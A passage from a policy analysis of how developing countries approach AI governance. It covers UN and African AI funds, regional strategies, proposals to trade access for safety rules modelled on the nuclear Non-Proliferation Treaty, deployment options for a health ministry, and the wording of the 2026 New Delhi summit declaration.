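One idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Guterres compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. The comparison is weaker than it looks because governments require passengers to pay the airline charge, while the technology companies could stop donating at any time. The 1% levy that France considered before the Paris summit was closer to the airline charge.

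Guterres also proposes bonds like those already used to fund vaccines. Investors would provide the money at once, backed by donor governments' promises to pay over many years. Another option is for creditors to cancel a poor country's debt if it invests the same amount in AI. This would only partly relieve the country's budget, because the government would still have to spend the money and might prefer to spend it on other needs, such as nurses.

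At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres said the fund's target was $3 billion. He called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to United Nations in India. That July in Shanghai, he again called for the fund's creation and promised recommendations soon, so the fund still did not exist almost two years after the advisory body's report. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone for the financing commitment, delivery of the Secretary-General's report, and marks it "completed".

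### Africa: a strategy and a $60 billion proposal

In July 2024, without waiting for the UN, ministers of the African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a continental AI strategy at a meeting in Ghana. To improve access to AI, they want better infrastructure, more AI education and research, and help for local companies, so that Africans can develop systems for African needs rather than only buy them. They also want governments to work with industry and with each other.

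The African strategy groups AI risks by what they damage, such as the environment or African values, while the EU's AI Act ranks systems by how dangerous they are, from minimal risk to uses it bans outright. Under African values, the strategy lists disinformation, threats to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge. It also counts unemployment and gender inequality as risks. The strategy is a good guide to what worries African governments, but the European ranking would be more helpful to a regulator deciding whether a hospital may use a particular product.

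Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as guidance that could one day lead to a binding African agreement. National rules were still at an early stage in mid-2025. Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies, and around 38 whose data protection laws cover automated processing. Such laws can stop a company from misusing a patient's records, but they do not require it to show that its diagnosis is right.

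The biggest financial proposal came from Kigali, where Rwanda and the World Economic Forum held the Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025. More than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries attended. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 states endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The fund would pay for basic AI infrastructure and take on some of the risk of investing in young companies. The signatories also committed to ethical, inclusive and sustainable AI, and said Africa should become a leader in governing it.

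The $60 billion African fund is 20 times the UN's upper target, and no African government could provide more than a small part of it. Three months after Kigali, Guterres listed the fund among several recent announcements that were promising but largely preliminary, and noted that several had no clearly identified source of money. Even if fully financed, the fund would not cover the 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa.

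Money that makes start-ups less risky for investors tends to go where there are start-ups, which in Africa means cities such as Lagos, Nairobi and Cape Town. The UN's proposed fund is much smaller but would start with the countries investors avoid, so the two would complement each other if both existed.

### Southeast Asia and Latin America

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has done more practical work on safety than most regional groups. Its February 2024 Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, a voluntary handbook for companies and governments, sorts uses of AI into three levels by how severe and how likely the harm is. At the lowest level a system may run with very little supervision, at the middle level people step in when needed, and at the highest a human stays in control throughout. The guide includes case studies and a risk assessment template that a small company can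 fill in without hiring a consultant.

The access part of the guide covers retraining workers, improving school lessons, funding research and supporting AI companies. The guide is cautious, written for a region that includes both Singapore, which has its own safety institute, and Laos. Okolo and Raji doubt that all members are equally ready to apply it.

ASEAN's planned Digital Economy Framework Agreement may bring a firmer commitment. ITU reports that it would be the first trade pact to require shared facilities for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. This is promising for developing countries. Cambodian officials, for example, could use a shared facility to check a foreign model that their ministry could not examine alone. Companies would have a reason to cooperate because the agreement would also make it easier to move data across the region.

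In the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, Latin American governments adopted all ten principles of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and gave priority to human rights, indigenous knowledge and the region's own development needs. Unlike ASEAN's approach, the declaration has no scale of risks. Governments in the region also began work on an intergovernmental council to bring their national policies closer together, and they met again in Montevideo a year later.

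### BRICS and the G20

BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted more members. Its leaders issued a Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and insisted on each country's right to make its own rules. They asked for capacity-building and fair access to the technology, and supported open-source AI. Their safety concerns included unauthorised use of data, and they wanted fair payment for people whose work companies use to train models.

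The countries making this demand have very different interests. China has leading AI companies, while Ethiopia, which joined BRICS in 2024, has none. Both can support a larger role for the UN, where each has one vote, and object to rules made in Washington or Brussels. But the statement does not commit China to share its computing power with Ethiopia.

South Africa put AI on the agenda of the G20, a group of major economies, during its 2025 presidency. The leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November was the group's first in Africa. The United States boycotted the summit over President Trump's accusations about the treatment of white South Africans, a dispute unrelated to AI, and did not join the declaration. The other leaders supported safe and trustworthy AI and welcomed an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary platform meant to expand computing power, skills and local datasets on the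 continent.

The absence of the United States made agreement easier but weakened the result, because much of the computing power an African initiative would need is under American control.

In Johannesburg, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made the most specific proposal on AI safety. He called for a global compact to prevent the misuse of AI, based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, with strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also favoured open-source technology over exclusive models. Modi was due to host the next AI summit in New Delhi three months later, which put him in a better position than most leaders to pursue his proposal.

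### Shared demands and real differences

The most widely shared demand among developing countries is to build AI as well as use it, and to help shape the rules. They were still making this demand in September 2026, when the Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards" they had little part in shaping, as The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports. According to the same article, 128 delegations raised AI in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022.

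They also agree that safety covers language, culture, jobs and unfair treatment. The two UN resolutions and the African Union's risk categories barely mention the dangers that ministers described in Seoul, such as help with biological weapons or models that evade human oversight. The omission is understandable for governments that have never been able to examine an advanced model, but it leaves them dependent on others for protection from those dangers and allows richer governments to treat severe risks as their own subject.

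#### How much to regulate

Developing countries' agreement in these forums does not extend to domestic policy. By mid-2025, several Latin American legislatures were considering strict AI laws. Brazil's bill would require a risk assessment before a system goes on sale and set penalties for violations. A Mexican bill from 2024 would require companies to get official approval before deploying a system and copyright holders' consent before training one. Chile's bill would apply to AI used in Chile, wherever the company is based.

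ASEAN preferred voluntary guidance, and India's new safety institute was to have no regulatory powers. A Kenyan bill would require licences for AI and robotics, which critics thought could hold back innovation. A Nigerian bill sets out general duties and penalties but does not distinguish between dangerous and harmless systems.

Many of the stricter bills borrow from the EU. Okolo and Raji report the objection that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms and far fewer officials to enforce them. The objection is a strong one, because without trained inspectors a licensing law can easily become a fee that honest companies pay and others ignore. It also supports the case for capacity-building, because a country that wants strict rules needs more of it than one that wants none.

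The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, opened for signature in September 2024. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, a role many governments were asking for. Yet Okolo and Raji found that no country from what they call the Global Majority, including these five, had signed as of July 2025.

#### Open models

Open models have broad support. Guterres recommends them for local developers with few resources, and both Modi and the BRICS leaders favour open-source technology. Only the two UN resolutions mention the risks as well as the benefits, and neither suggests how to tell when a model is too dangerous to release.

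The stricter national bills are hard to reconcile with this enthusiasm for open models. A regulator can refuse to license a company's chatbot, but it has little control over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A country that wants both open models and approval before use would probably have to regulate the hospital or bank that runs the model, since the developer may be abroad and may not know who is using it.

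#### China or American companies

Few governments wanted to choose between the two powers. The American resolution had 123 co-sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140, so at least 70 of the UN's 193 members must have co-sponsored both. They gave up nothing by doing so, but choosing whose chips, cloud services and models to build on is harder, because changing supplier later means retraining staff and rewriting software.

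Their starting positions also differ. India has the engineers and the market to bargain with both sides. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, whose members are mostly rich countries, and Microsoft plans a large investment there. Smaller countries may accept the first offer they get, whether from an American company or through the AI cooperation organisation that China set up in 2026. The Kigali fund could reduce reliance on both by building more of the infrastructure in Africa. But private investors are, by Guterres's account, least likely to fund it in the countries that have the least equipment of their own.

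## The case for linking access to safety rules, and the objections

By the end of 2025, developing countries had asked for safety and access in the same resolutions and declarations, but as separate requests. Some researchers and diplomats want to combine the two in one deal. Countries would accept rules on dangerous AI, and those that lead in AI would share technology, services or money with the rest. Researchers call the second part benefit sharing. The usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which developing countries were still complaining about in 2026.

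### The argument

In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Rules on dangerous AI need the consent of many countries.
- Countries shut out of the benefits of AI have little reason to consent.
- Access to those benefits should therefore be part of the agreement.

Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

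One argument for seeking wide consent to safety rules is that harm from AI can cross borders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a collective action problem in which all states may gain from a common safety standard, but each may be tempted to ignore it, especially if it hopes to build its own AI industry. If only countries that follow the standard receive the shared benefits, each has more to lose by ignoring it.

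Some people dispute that many countries must agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with few deciding parties so that it can act quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could enforce limits without worldwide agreement.

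This is plausible for training the largest models, which takes enormous data centres that few countries have, but much less so for controlling what people do with a model they have already downloaded. Governments can't control that use without help from police and regulators wherever people run the model, and Stauffacher notes that capable models increasingly run on local devices.

The claim that excluded countries have little reason to consent is too strong. An engineered pandemic would hit a country with few hospitals very hard, so its government has good reason to want rules even if it gets nothing in return. But it may be less willing to put money and staff into enforcing them. A ministry with three AI specialists may not want them to spend their time on inspections that mainly reassure Washington.

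These countries also have some access to AI already. By early 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model. But Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

#### What a deal might contain

Stauffacher would limit the binding rules to loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply only to models that clearly surpass earlier ones and that developers trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on tests and incident reports and decide everything else for themselves. He compares this approach to the rules governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, which set shared standards only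 for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system. Governments would negotiate the access commitments together with the binding rules, in the UN's Global Dialogue.

Others would start with a smaller group of countries. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which members of a coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread high-risk capabilities. They would attract other countries by sharing benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

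Chinese researchers also want to link safety and inclusion, but on different terms. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls for reducing opportunities to cooperate. A developing country could therefore receive two offers of access with different rules attached.

Two Oxford papers try to take both sides' worries into account. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) calls for excluded countries to take part in decisions, but also for mechanisms to assure the leading states that wider access is safe. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with a commitment not to spread dangerous capabilities.

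### What the leading countries could share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms of benefit sharing.

| Form | Examples | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing time, training, datasets, details of training methods | Local developers can build for local needs | One resource is worth little without the others |
| Use of finished systems | Cheaper subscriptions, hosted models, open-weight models | Users avoid the cost of developing a model | Misuse, and poor internet and electricity |
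| Money | Company profits, taxes, dividends from shares in AI firms | Recipients decide what to buy | Companies and voters have to agree to give it away |

AI resources are hard to share one at a time because each depends on the others. A university with donated chips still needs engineers to use them, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

Cheaper AI subscriptions look easier to offer, since streaming and software companies already charge less in poorer countries. But customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and some AI companies were losing money even at full price. Governments can also lend poorer countries money to buy AI from the lender's companies. The US Export-Import Bank did this between January 2020 and September 2023, but approved less than $8 million.

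The boldest proposals would share the financial gains from AI. Under a "Windfall Clause", AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, and they would do so before earning such profits, while the promise still cost them little. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a related idea, a trust for all living people that would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI. Experience with foreign aid gives little reason for optimism, though. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries met the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid.

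*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, summarises a workshop that produced more modest proposals. One was to offer models, datasets and software connections as shared public infrastructure, much as India did with its digital payment system. Another was to pool patents, which has helped make medicines cheaper. China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to figures cited by Okolo and Raji, so a pool without Chinese companies would leave out most AI patents.

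A safety bargain is easier to enforce if the giver can take the benefit back. A cloud company can cut off computing time if a country breaks the rules, but nobody can withdraw an engineer's training or a model that people have already downloaded. The benefits most useful for enforcing safety rules are therefore often those that leave the recipient most dependent.

### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known attempt to trade technology for restraint. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These states promise not to help others obtain nuclear weapons. All other members give up such weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that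 they do not divert nuclear material to make them.

In return, members have the right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members that can help others should do so, with due consideration for developing regions. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

The treaty makes inspection a condition of trade. Members may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards.

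#### What it delivered and what it did not

Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. No one can know how many there would have been without it.

The promised help has been more modest. The IAEA set a target of €96 million for its Technical Cooperation Fund in 2024, slightly less than France gave to Current AI at the Paris summit. Of the agency's 177 member states, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Some countries and organisations gave money or equipment separately.

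The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) sets out the complaints of a large group of mostly developing countries. They object to "undue restrictions" on exports of peaceful nuclear technology and say that suppliers must not use safety and security as a pretext for such restrictions. They want more money for unfunded technical projects. They also complain that some states outside the treaty have obtained nuclear materials and expertise, sometimes from the nuclear powers, so a country could stay out of the treaty and still get some of the benefits of joining. In a working paper, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) asked suppliers to lift all restrictions on members that accept full IAEA safeguards.

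Disarmament has gone badly too. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without an agreed text for the third time in a row. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* attributes the failure largely to a dispute over Iran, but also to a wider sense that the nuclear powers expect restraint from others without showing it themselves.

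The treaty's wording helps explain the imbalance. States without nuclear weapons had to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring them into effect within another 18 months. The treaty sets no deadline or amount for the technical help it promises. A similar deal on AI should set dates and amounts for both sides' commitments.

#### Where AI differs

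An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. This makes AI much cheaper to share than a reactor, but it also makes it impossible to be sure of getting every copy back. Uranium is easier to control because it is heavy and scarce, and inspectors can measure it.

Private companies also hold most of the technology. A government that promised poorer countries cheap access to a leading model would have to pay the company or pass a law to make it comply.

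Peaceful and military uses of AI are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can check how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same AI model can help one person interpret a laboratory test and another plan an attack. Computers have raised this problem before. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, the Reagan administration spent years debating whether to let India buy an American supercomputer, because the Pentagon worried about India's nuclear weapons programme. The administration eventually licensed a mid-powered machine.

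AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology because its supply chain is more concentrated. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international export controls, while one to three companies dominate many steps in the AI supply chain. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would promote access and check safety, and an agreement under which only countries that comply with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Governments would register each chip, track its owners and carry out random audits.

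Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to train powerful models with less computing power or across many sites. The agreement would also need a fund for poorer countries, because a country like Malawi could comply with every safeguard and gain the right to buy chips it cannot afford.

### One health ministry, three routes

Suppose a health ministry in a lower-income country wants an AI assistant that answers nurses' questions in Hausa about symptoms and drug doses. The ministry could use a model on a foreign company's servers, run an open-weight model on servers in its own country, or train its own model on subsidised compute.

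Say the ministry has 10,000 nurses, and each nurse sends the assistant a million tokens (short pieces of text) a month and receives a million back. At the January 2025 price that Dennis and colleagues give for one leading model, this would cost $18 a month per nurse, or about $2.2 million a year in total. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling, so the bill would probably be lower now.

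| | Foreign company's servers | Open-weight model at home | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2.2 million a year, little at the start | No licence fee, but chips, electricity and engineers | Potentially tens of millions of dollars, whoever pays |
| Control | The company decides most things | The ministry can adapt the model and keep patient data at home | The ministry chooses the data and design |
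| Dependence | On the company, its government and the internet connection | On imported chips and foreign developers' future releases | On chips, the subsidy and a few specialists |
| Who can correct a fault | Mainly the company | The ministry's engineers | The ministry's developers |
| Who can stop misuse | The company | The ministry on its own servers, nobody elsewhere | The ministry, if it keeps the weights secure |

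If 16 advanced chips could handle the work, the chips for the open-weight route would cost $320,000 to $480,000 at early 2025 prices. Over several years, engineers could easily cost more than the chips. Training a large model would cost far more. The computing for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, enough to pay for the hosted service for about 36 years. A small medical model would cost far less to train but would probably be worse at unusual questions. A subsidy, such as the one India offers its own developers, changes who pays but doesn't reduce the computing needed for training.

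#### When something goes wrong

The assistant might sometimes recommend too high a dose for children, but only in Hausa. With the hosted model, the ministry could block questions about doses that same day and report the fault. The company could then correct the fault for every customer at once, but the company would also decide how urgent the problem is.

If the model is open-weight, the ministry's engineers can retrain it on corrected examples or connect it to an official list of doses. They don't have to wait for anyone, but they must install later safety improvements themselves. If the ministry trained the model, its developers can also look for the cause of an error in the training data, unless they have left for better-paid jobs abroad.

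The ministry's use of an open-weight model, however, adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse. A company that hosts a model can notice someone planning an attack and suspend the account. The ministry can do the same on its own servers, but it cannot stop a criminal who has downloaded the model elsewhere. The developer created that risk by publishing the weights, which the criminal could have downloaded whether or not the ministry used the model.

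#### Which route makes sense

Events in 2026 made dependence on foreign servers look riskier. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites the Trump administration's restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. An open-weight model on rented foreign servers would have been just as exposed to such attacks.

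Open-weight models create a different kind of dependence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. There are a few alternatives, including Nigeria's multilingual N-ATLAS and Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers also published the training data and methods.

For a ministry with even a small technical team, adapting an open-weight model is probably the best choice. Stauffacher argues that adaptation brings most of the development benefits at a fraction of the cost of training a model. A ministry without engineers would be safer with a hosted service, because it could not fix an open-weight model that failed. Training a large model from scratch makes little sense for a single ministry, though several countries might do it together.

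### Objections and replies

#### Access spreads dangerous capability

Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from sharing powerful AI could outweigh all the benefits. Wider access can extend to people who want to attack others, and more competition may push developers to cut back on testing.

The strength of this objection depends on what countries share. Money, internet cables and Hausa datasets add little danger. Hosted models and cloud computing carry more risk, but the provider can limit what customers do and end their access. The objection applies fully to the weights of the most dangerous models and to very large amounts of computing power.

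The form of sharing also affects competition between states. If a leading country shares its profits, others lose less by falling behind and have less reason to race. But if it shares the technology itself, a country that had given up may come close enough to winning to rejoin the race.

#### Nobody can recall open weights

Argüello (2025), in *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance*, calls the release of a model's weights a "point of no return". This is true even if the recipient promises to behave well.

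How much it matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that open-weight models are catching up quickly. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a reasonable rough guide to the gap between closed and open models, because Chinese developers release several of their leading models with open weights.

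The seven-month gap gives governments some time to learn what a closed model can do and prepare before people can download something similar. It also means a health ministry loses little by using an open-weight model, since answering a nurse's question about malaria rarely requires the newest system. But seven months is very short for a hospital that has to replace old computers, and a dangerous ability is still dangerous when open-weight models gain it later.

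The best reply is to base each model's release on tests of what it can do. Developers could freely publish the weights of most models but withhold those of any model that gives serious help with, for example, biological weapons. Developing countries should help set that limit, because they would lose the most if it were too strict and are least equipped to cope if it is too loose.

#### Safety rules protect the companies already in the lead

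JD Vance made this argument in Paris, but it is a weak objection to Stauffacher's threshold. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the binding rules would begin at somewhere between five and 50 times that amount. A start-up that adapts an existing model would use far less computing than that.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, go further and argue that investing in safety helps emerging economies innovate. That is plausible in medicine, where a small company may find it easier to sell a product that has passed credible tests. But this benefit depends on affordable testing, which many countries do not yet have.

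The objection becomes stronger as the rules become stricter. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build equally capable systems, so regulators may have to lower the threshold. Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, countries that did not join could not own AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. Even if its only purpose were safety, such a treaty could make it very hard for newcomers to catch up.

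#### Access programmes create dependence

A donor can withdraw its help after a country has built its hospital software around it. The donor can also require the recipient to use only one company's cloud or forbid it to develop competing models. Dennis and colleagues point to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, under which restrictive licences sometimes prevented poorer countries from adapting the green technology they received.

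But refusing help does not make a country independent. Okolo and Raji describe how countries without their own AI already have to use systems that companies designed for very different conditions. A well-designed programme can at least reduce this dependence, for instance by using several suppliers, guaranteeing funding for years ahead and paying for skills and datasets that remain after the donor leaves.

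This makes the safety rules harder to enforce, because a donor cannot threaten to take back what it has given permanently. It could still make future payments depend on compliance, as long as an independent body judged whether the recipient had complied.

#### Countries without advanced developers have little to trade

Developing countries have some things to offer. Their growing populations are future customers, their votes count at the UN, and their customs officers can help stop buyers from reselling restricted chips. The United States and China both want other countries' support for their approaches to AI.

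Still, the recent history of export controls supports the objection. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, it needed cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, none of them poor and all home to important companies in the supply chain. India or Malaysia might manage to bargain alone, but most developing countries would do better to bargain together through the Group of 77 and China, their main negotiating bloc at the UN.

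Even then, the leading powers may not value the poorest countries' consent enough to fund a large programme in exchange for it, so the case for helping these countries has to rest mainly on other grounds. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* argues that markets alone may not spread the gains from advanced AI and that many places need investment before people can benefit at all. That is a reason to fund computing and training in Malawi even if Malawi has no safety concession to offer in return.

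## New Delhi, February 2026: the negotiation and text of the declaration

India became the first developing country to host an AI summit when it held the New Delhi meeting from 16 to 20 February 2026. Any bargain between safety rules and access needs a meeting like this, where developing countries help to set the agenda. Eventually 92 countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The governments wrote mostly about spreading AI and its benefits. They promised no money or computing power, asked nothing of the companies that build the strongest models, and did not use the word "safety".

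### How India prepared the summit

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced at the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, that New Delhi would host the next one. He presented it as a chance to put the priorities of emerging and developing economies at the centre of the debate, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* on Sunil Abraham's website. His government chose three guiding principles (people, planet and progress) and seven themes, which it called chakras. A working group for each theme met between October 2025 and January 2026. More than 100 countries took part, according to PIB's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an official guide.

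| Theme | Co-chairs besides India | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Philippines, Rwanda | Skills, and help for workers whose jobs change |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Nigeria, Switzerland | AI that works across languages, regions and abilities |
| Safe and trusted AI | Brazil, Japan | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | None listed | Wider participation in research that uses AI |
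| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | France | AI that needs less energy and fewer resources |
| Democratising AI resources | Egypt, Kenya | Fairer access to computing power, data and infrastructure |
| Economic development and social good | Indonesia, Netherlands | Expanding uses of AI that bring measurable results |

Seven of the eleven foreign co-chairs were developing countries. The United States, Britain and China led none of the groups.

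Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI with Brazil and Japan. The group met in Chennai in December, alongside a public conference on AI safety. Indian officials wanted it to strengthen countries' capacity to govern AI and help them learn from one another. Those aims suit a government that buys AI from abroad. However, none of the seven themes clearly covered the question ministers had left open in Seoul of at what point a model's risks become severe.

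Egypt and Kenya co-chaired the group on AI resources with Saurabh Garg, the top official in India's statistics ministry. Kenya also belongs to the network of safety institutes, so its officials took part in international work on both safety and access. The Indian guide's description of the group's task recommends open infrastructure combined with "multilateral cooperation", meaning cooperation between governments. In the declaration, governments instead call for "multistakeholder engagement", which also includes companies and other private bodies. A Brazilian policy specialist later objected to this choice.

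### Who came

The summit was by far the largest of the series. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's report, reports more than 300,000 registered delegates, 500 sessions, 20 heads of government and 60 ministers, compared with about 100 participants at Bletchley Park. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, said the government had opened up attendance to give more people access to leading thinkers on AI.

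Crowds and security arrangements disrupted the summit. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes long queues, closed roads and delegates who could not reach their own panels. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026), Hickok, Mohan and colleagues find that governments have gradually given researchers and civil society more chances to take part over the four summits, but that meaningful participation is still limited. Students and engineers could attend the exhibition in New Delhi, but according to Apar Gupta, an Indian lawyer and digital rights advocate, company heads met national leaders behind closed doors while civil society stayed outside.

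African governments were thinly represented at the summit, which was meant to amplify the voices of countries like theirs. *India AI Impact Summit*, by the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, lists only two African heads of state, those of Mauritius and Seychelles. Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers.

#### The Chinese delegation

China sent a delegation, though Perrigo's description of the country as "all but absent" is fair for its companies and senior leaders. I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, addressed the plenary on 19 February. He promoted President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and the UN resolution on capacity-building that China had led in 2024. Liang Zheng, of the same institute, had served as China's expert in the working group on resilience and made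 recommendations on the summit's final documents.

The dates partly explain the low turnout. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official cited in another Brookings commentary, noted that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. China and India are also strategic rivals, so a high-level Chinese visit was never certain. The absence of Chinese companies mattered to developing countries because, as DGA Group notes, Chinese laboratories dominate the supply of open models, which many delegates in New Delhi said they wanted.

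### What the governments agreed to

The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the list of endorsers, is about 900 words long and not legally binding. In most sections, the governments explain why a subject matters and then mention a voluntary initiative that deals with it.

The governments usually "take note of" an initiative, a phrase that appears six times in the declaration. In diplomatic usage, this means they acknowledge that the initiative exists, without approving it or agreeing to join. They take note, for example, of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for widening access to AI resources. "Recognize" is slightly more favorable. The governments "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and guidance, and recognize that a set of principles on efficient AI "would guide us".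 Neither verb requires a government to do anything. At Bletchley, by comparison, governments had "resolved" to work together on the risks of frontier AI.

The adjectives weaken the text further. "Voluntary" appears ten times, about once every 90 words, and "non-binding" three times. The text applies both words to the Charter, although a government that only takes note of a framework in a political declaration has no obligation under it anyway. The firmest language is about attitudes, with governments saying they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

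#### Access

The governments say that accessible and affordable AI resources are critical to enabling "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". The word "develop" is useful here because developing countries are demanding to build AI as well as use it. The governments also call affordable internet connections a prerequisite for AI and say that open-source applications can, "where appropriate", help AI systems spread.

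But nobody commits to supplying any of this, and the phrase "developing countries" does not appear. The passage refers to "all countries", so a rich country that is short of chips could cite it as easily as a poor one.

#### Security

The declaration's passage on the dangers of AI is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". The governments say in it that better understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". They also recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

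The governments thus let industry lead without saying what its measures should achieve. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "safe", "risk" or "harm", or any term for the most capable models.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Governments "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build capacity | They stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build capacity | They "recognize the importance" of affordable AI resources for "all countries" |
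| Dangers | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", from misuse or loss of control | Risks to information integrity | "Potential security aspects", with no examples |
| Developers | Should test their systems | Governments "note" the companies' earlier pledges | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Did not yet exist | Governments commit to starting them | No mention |

A word search can understate what a short text covers. The governments endorse "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, which plausibly includes much of what engineers mean by safety. The bigger problem is that a health ministry reading the declaration will not learn that a model might help someone attack the ministry's computers, give patients wrong advice or treat some of them unfairly.

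The access passage is also weaker than the one in Paris, where governments named developing countries and called for urgency. Attention at the summits has clearly moved from danger to access since 2023, but the commitments on access have not become firmer.

### The changes made before the leaders arrived

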